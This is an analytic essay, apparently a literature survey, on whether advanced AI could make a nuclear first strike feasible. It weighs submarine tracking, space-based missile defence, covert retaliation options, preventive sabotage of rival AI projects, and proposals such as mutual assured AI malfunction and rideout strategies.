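Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, think deterrence will probably survive because an attacker has to find and destroy hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air simultaneously. It cannot make up for a missed submarine by destroying more silos. Rivals would also respond, often with methods that need no advanced AI, such as nets over roads, decoys or faster launchers, so a state far behind in AI could still hide its mobile launchers.

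They also argue that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so there would be no trials to show how reliable it is. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, engineers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure.

The attacker could still test some parts of a first strike. It could test its sensors on its own submarines and secretly follow a rival's boats for months. Satellites show how many boats have left port, so the attacker would know if it had missed one, which is harder to establish for launchers. The lack of a full rehearsal is therefore a weaker objection to the search for submarines than to the attack itself. No test would show whether hundreds of weapons, hacks and interceptors would work together against an enemy that was trying to retaliate.

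In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Doubt about the system limits how attractive a strike can look, however good the system is. A president who sees a one-in-five chance of a hidden flaw cannot put the odds of success above 80 per cent. For a strike to seem worthwhile, the benefit of success would then have to be at least a quarter as large as the damage from retaliation. Telling the president that the system had become more confident would not remove this doubt.

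The political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that all of them would work. He also objects to assuming that AI can do anything physics allows, because no policy could protect against such an AI. This objection is fair as a rule for debate, but it does not rule out a discovery that nobody has thought of.

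Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that leaders would use such a capability. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. This precedent offers limited reassurance, because the early American arsenal was small and a leader who expected permanent dominance from a single strike would be more tempted to attack.

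Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident if AI progress is very fast. Lalwani said that such a "fast takeoff" could "really change the calculus", and both think governments should prepare for one even if it is unlikely. Winter-Levy argues that if AI progress produces a military advantage before a threatened state can adapt, that state is vulnerable until it does. It might not know this, because its satellites cannot photograph a rival's improvements in software that interprets existing intelligence.

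### What a state could build before its rival noticed

The parts of a first strike that AI could improve fastest are also the easiest to hide.

| Improvement | What the attacker must build | What the rival would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of existing images and signals | Software and computing power | Very little |
| Access to command networks | Malware | Nothing, unless it found the intruder |
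| Satellites that search for launchers and submarines | Hundreds or thousands of satellites | The launches, but perhaps not the purpose |
| Drones that follow submarines | A very large fleet | Drones at sea and construction in port |
| Missile defence in space | Tens of thousands of interceptors | The launches and the tests |

Pimpale's longer study proposes about 100,000 interceptors in space. To field that many in two to five years, a state would have to launch 55 to 137 a day, and the rival would see almost every launch. A government might disguise some weapons as civilian satellites, as in Pimpale's example of an orbital bombardment system that looks like a data centre in space. But if a single spy reveals the disguise, the rival learns that it is the intended target.

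The attacker could instead announce its new capability and hope the rival surrenders without a war. Pimpale thinks this could save millions of lives. The announcement would also give the rival time to respond, although an attacker with better AI might answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could introduce another.

A hidden improvement in software is most dangerous to a state with few survivable weapons. It might help an attacker find North Korea's launchers using satellites the attacker already has. Against Russia or China, the attacker would still need to track submarines and intercept any missiles that survived the strike, and both require large amounts of new hardware.

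Current leads look too short to make a first strike feasible. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed there and the build-up took two years, China would spend the last 17 months with AI at least as good as what the United States had at the start. But a state could widen its lead by using AI to develop better AI, and Pimpale expects such a feedback effect.

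A rival can also shorten the lead by stealing the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from taking a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also think an attacker might need to be many steps ahead for its AI to give it a decisive military advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American progress closely, so complete surprise is unlikely. A stolen model is of limited use to a state that lacks the chips to run it or the factories to build what it designs, but China is better placed than most states on both.

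*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore doubts that the United States could disarm China, because China could use its own AI to make its forces harder to destroy. Small nuclear powers look much more vulnerable. Russia falls between China and the small powers because it has a large, varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay expects deterrence to give Russia time that it cannot use, and eventually to leave it too poor and outdated to resist. That last step is doubtful, because the American economy is already almost 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States struggles to make Russia do what it wants.

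### Retaliation without missiles

Even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear weapon that arrives by truck or ship. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's use of trucks to carry drones to Russian air bases. Missile submarines could also hide in large lakes such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's navy.

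If a state hides ten nuclear devices abroad and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, there is a 65 per cent chance that the attacker misses at least one. But the attacker is almost certain to find at least one, and finding a foreign nuclear weapon under a city could start the war that the devices were supposed to prevent. Agents abroad would also need either the authority to detonate the devices or a reliable way to receive the order.

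A state could even threaten to explode weapons on its own territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe a hidden stockpile large enough to trigger nuclear winter, a severe disruption of the world's climate. No missile would have to reach the attacker, so missile defence would be useless. But the threat is hard to believe while the state has anything left to lose. A "dead hand", a system that detonates the weapons unless officers send a coded cancellation at regular intervals, could make it more credible. A lost code or a broken transmitter could then set off the stockpile in peacetime.

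The possibility of crude retaliation is therefore a strong objection to the claim that AI could make a first strike safe, but it is a poor basis for stability. Such retaliation also takes preparation, so it would not protect a state that did not know it had fallen behind. However, the attacker could not be sure that its rival was unprepared.

### The danger before the lead matures

A state that expects to lose its deterrent in five years has reason to act now. Pimpale suggests it could disrupt the leading state's chip supply, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. Bombing data centres would be the most extreme step and would probably start a war. The state would have to take any of these steps early, because the leader would already have its most capable models once the gap was large.

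A calculation with invented numbers illustrates when such an attack might look worthwhile. Suppose the weaker state believes there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will become able to disarm it, and a 50 per cent chance that the rival would then impose something as bad as nuclear war. Waiting carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If bombing the data centres carries a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war but is certain to end the project for good, attacking looks better. If the bombing has only a 50 per cent chance of ending the project, the total risk of disaster rises to 23.5 per cent and waiting looks better. An attack is therefore less tempting if the rival can rebuild quickly or has copies of its models elsewhere.

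Burdette and Demelash study these pressures for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is improbable in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The leader may therefore be as dangerous as the state falling behind. Discussing the study, the newsletter Import AI raises the possibility that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make them more likely to attack.

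Writers disagree about whether a threat to sabotage AI projects would prevent war or cause it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which each great power expects the others to disable any AI project aimed at dominating them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends restraint and reassurance. Mutual assured AI malfunction resembles nuclear deterrence, but its trigger is much less clear than a nuclear explosion, because governments could argue for months about whether a training run was a bid for dominance.

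In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open AI race might be safer, because the danger comes mainly from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage answers that speed itself makes companies and governments neglect safety. For nuclear forces, a short period of uncertainty helps only if the slower state can still protect its weapons during that time.

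Dispersing those weapons would be a less drastic response than attacking. If China kept more launchers in the field and more submarines at sea, a peacetime strike would lose much of its advantage. Constant patrols would also avoid the alarm that a sudden dispersal can cause, because a rival would see nothing new in satellite images when a crisis began.

Looser launch rules are riskier. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that a state worried about interception or hacking might let launcher crews decide when to fire, or remove steps from its launch procedure. If, as in the earlier example, one serious false alarm in 20 led to a launch, a state that loosened its rules ten years before its rival's project was due would run about a 5 per cent risk of launching by mistake, even if the project failed.

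Pimpale doubts that a treaty would solve the problem, because the leading state would give up an advantage and receive little in return. But the leader would also suffer from an accidental launch or an attack on its data centres, so it has some reason to accept limits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that a state make the AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, neither of which requires an agreement. A state with such defences could tolerate a rival's lead for longer.
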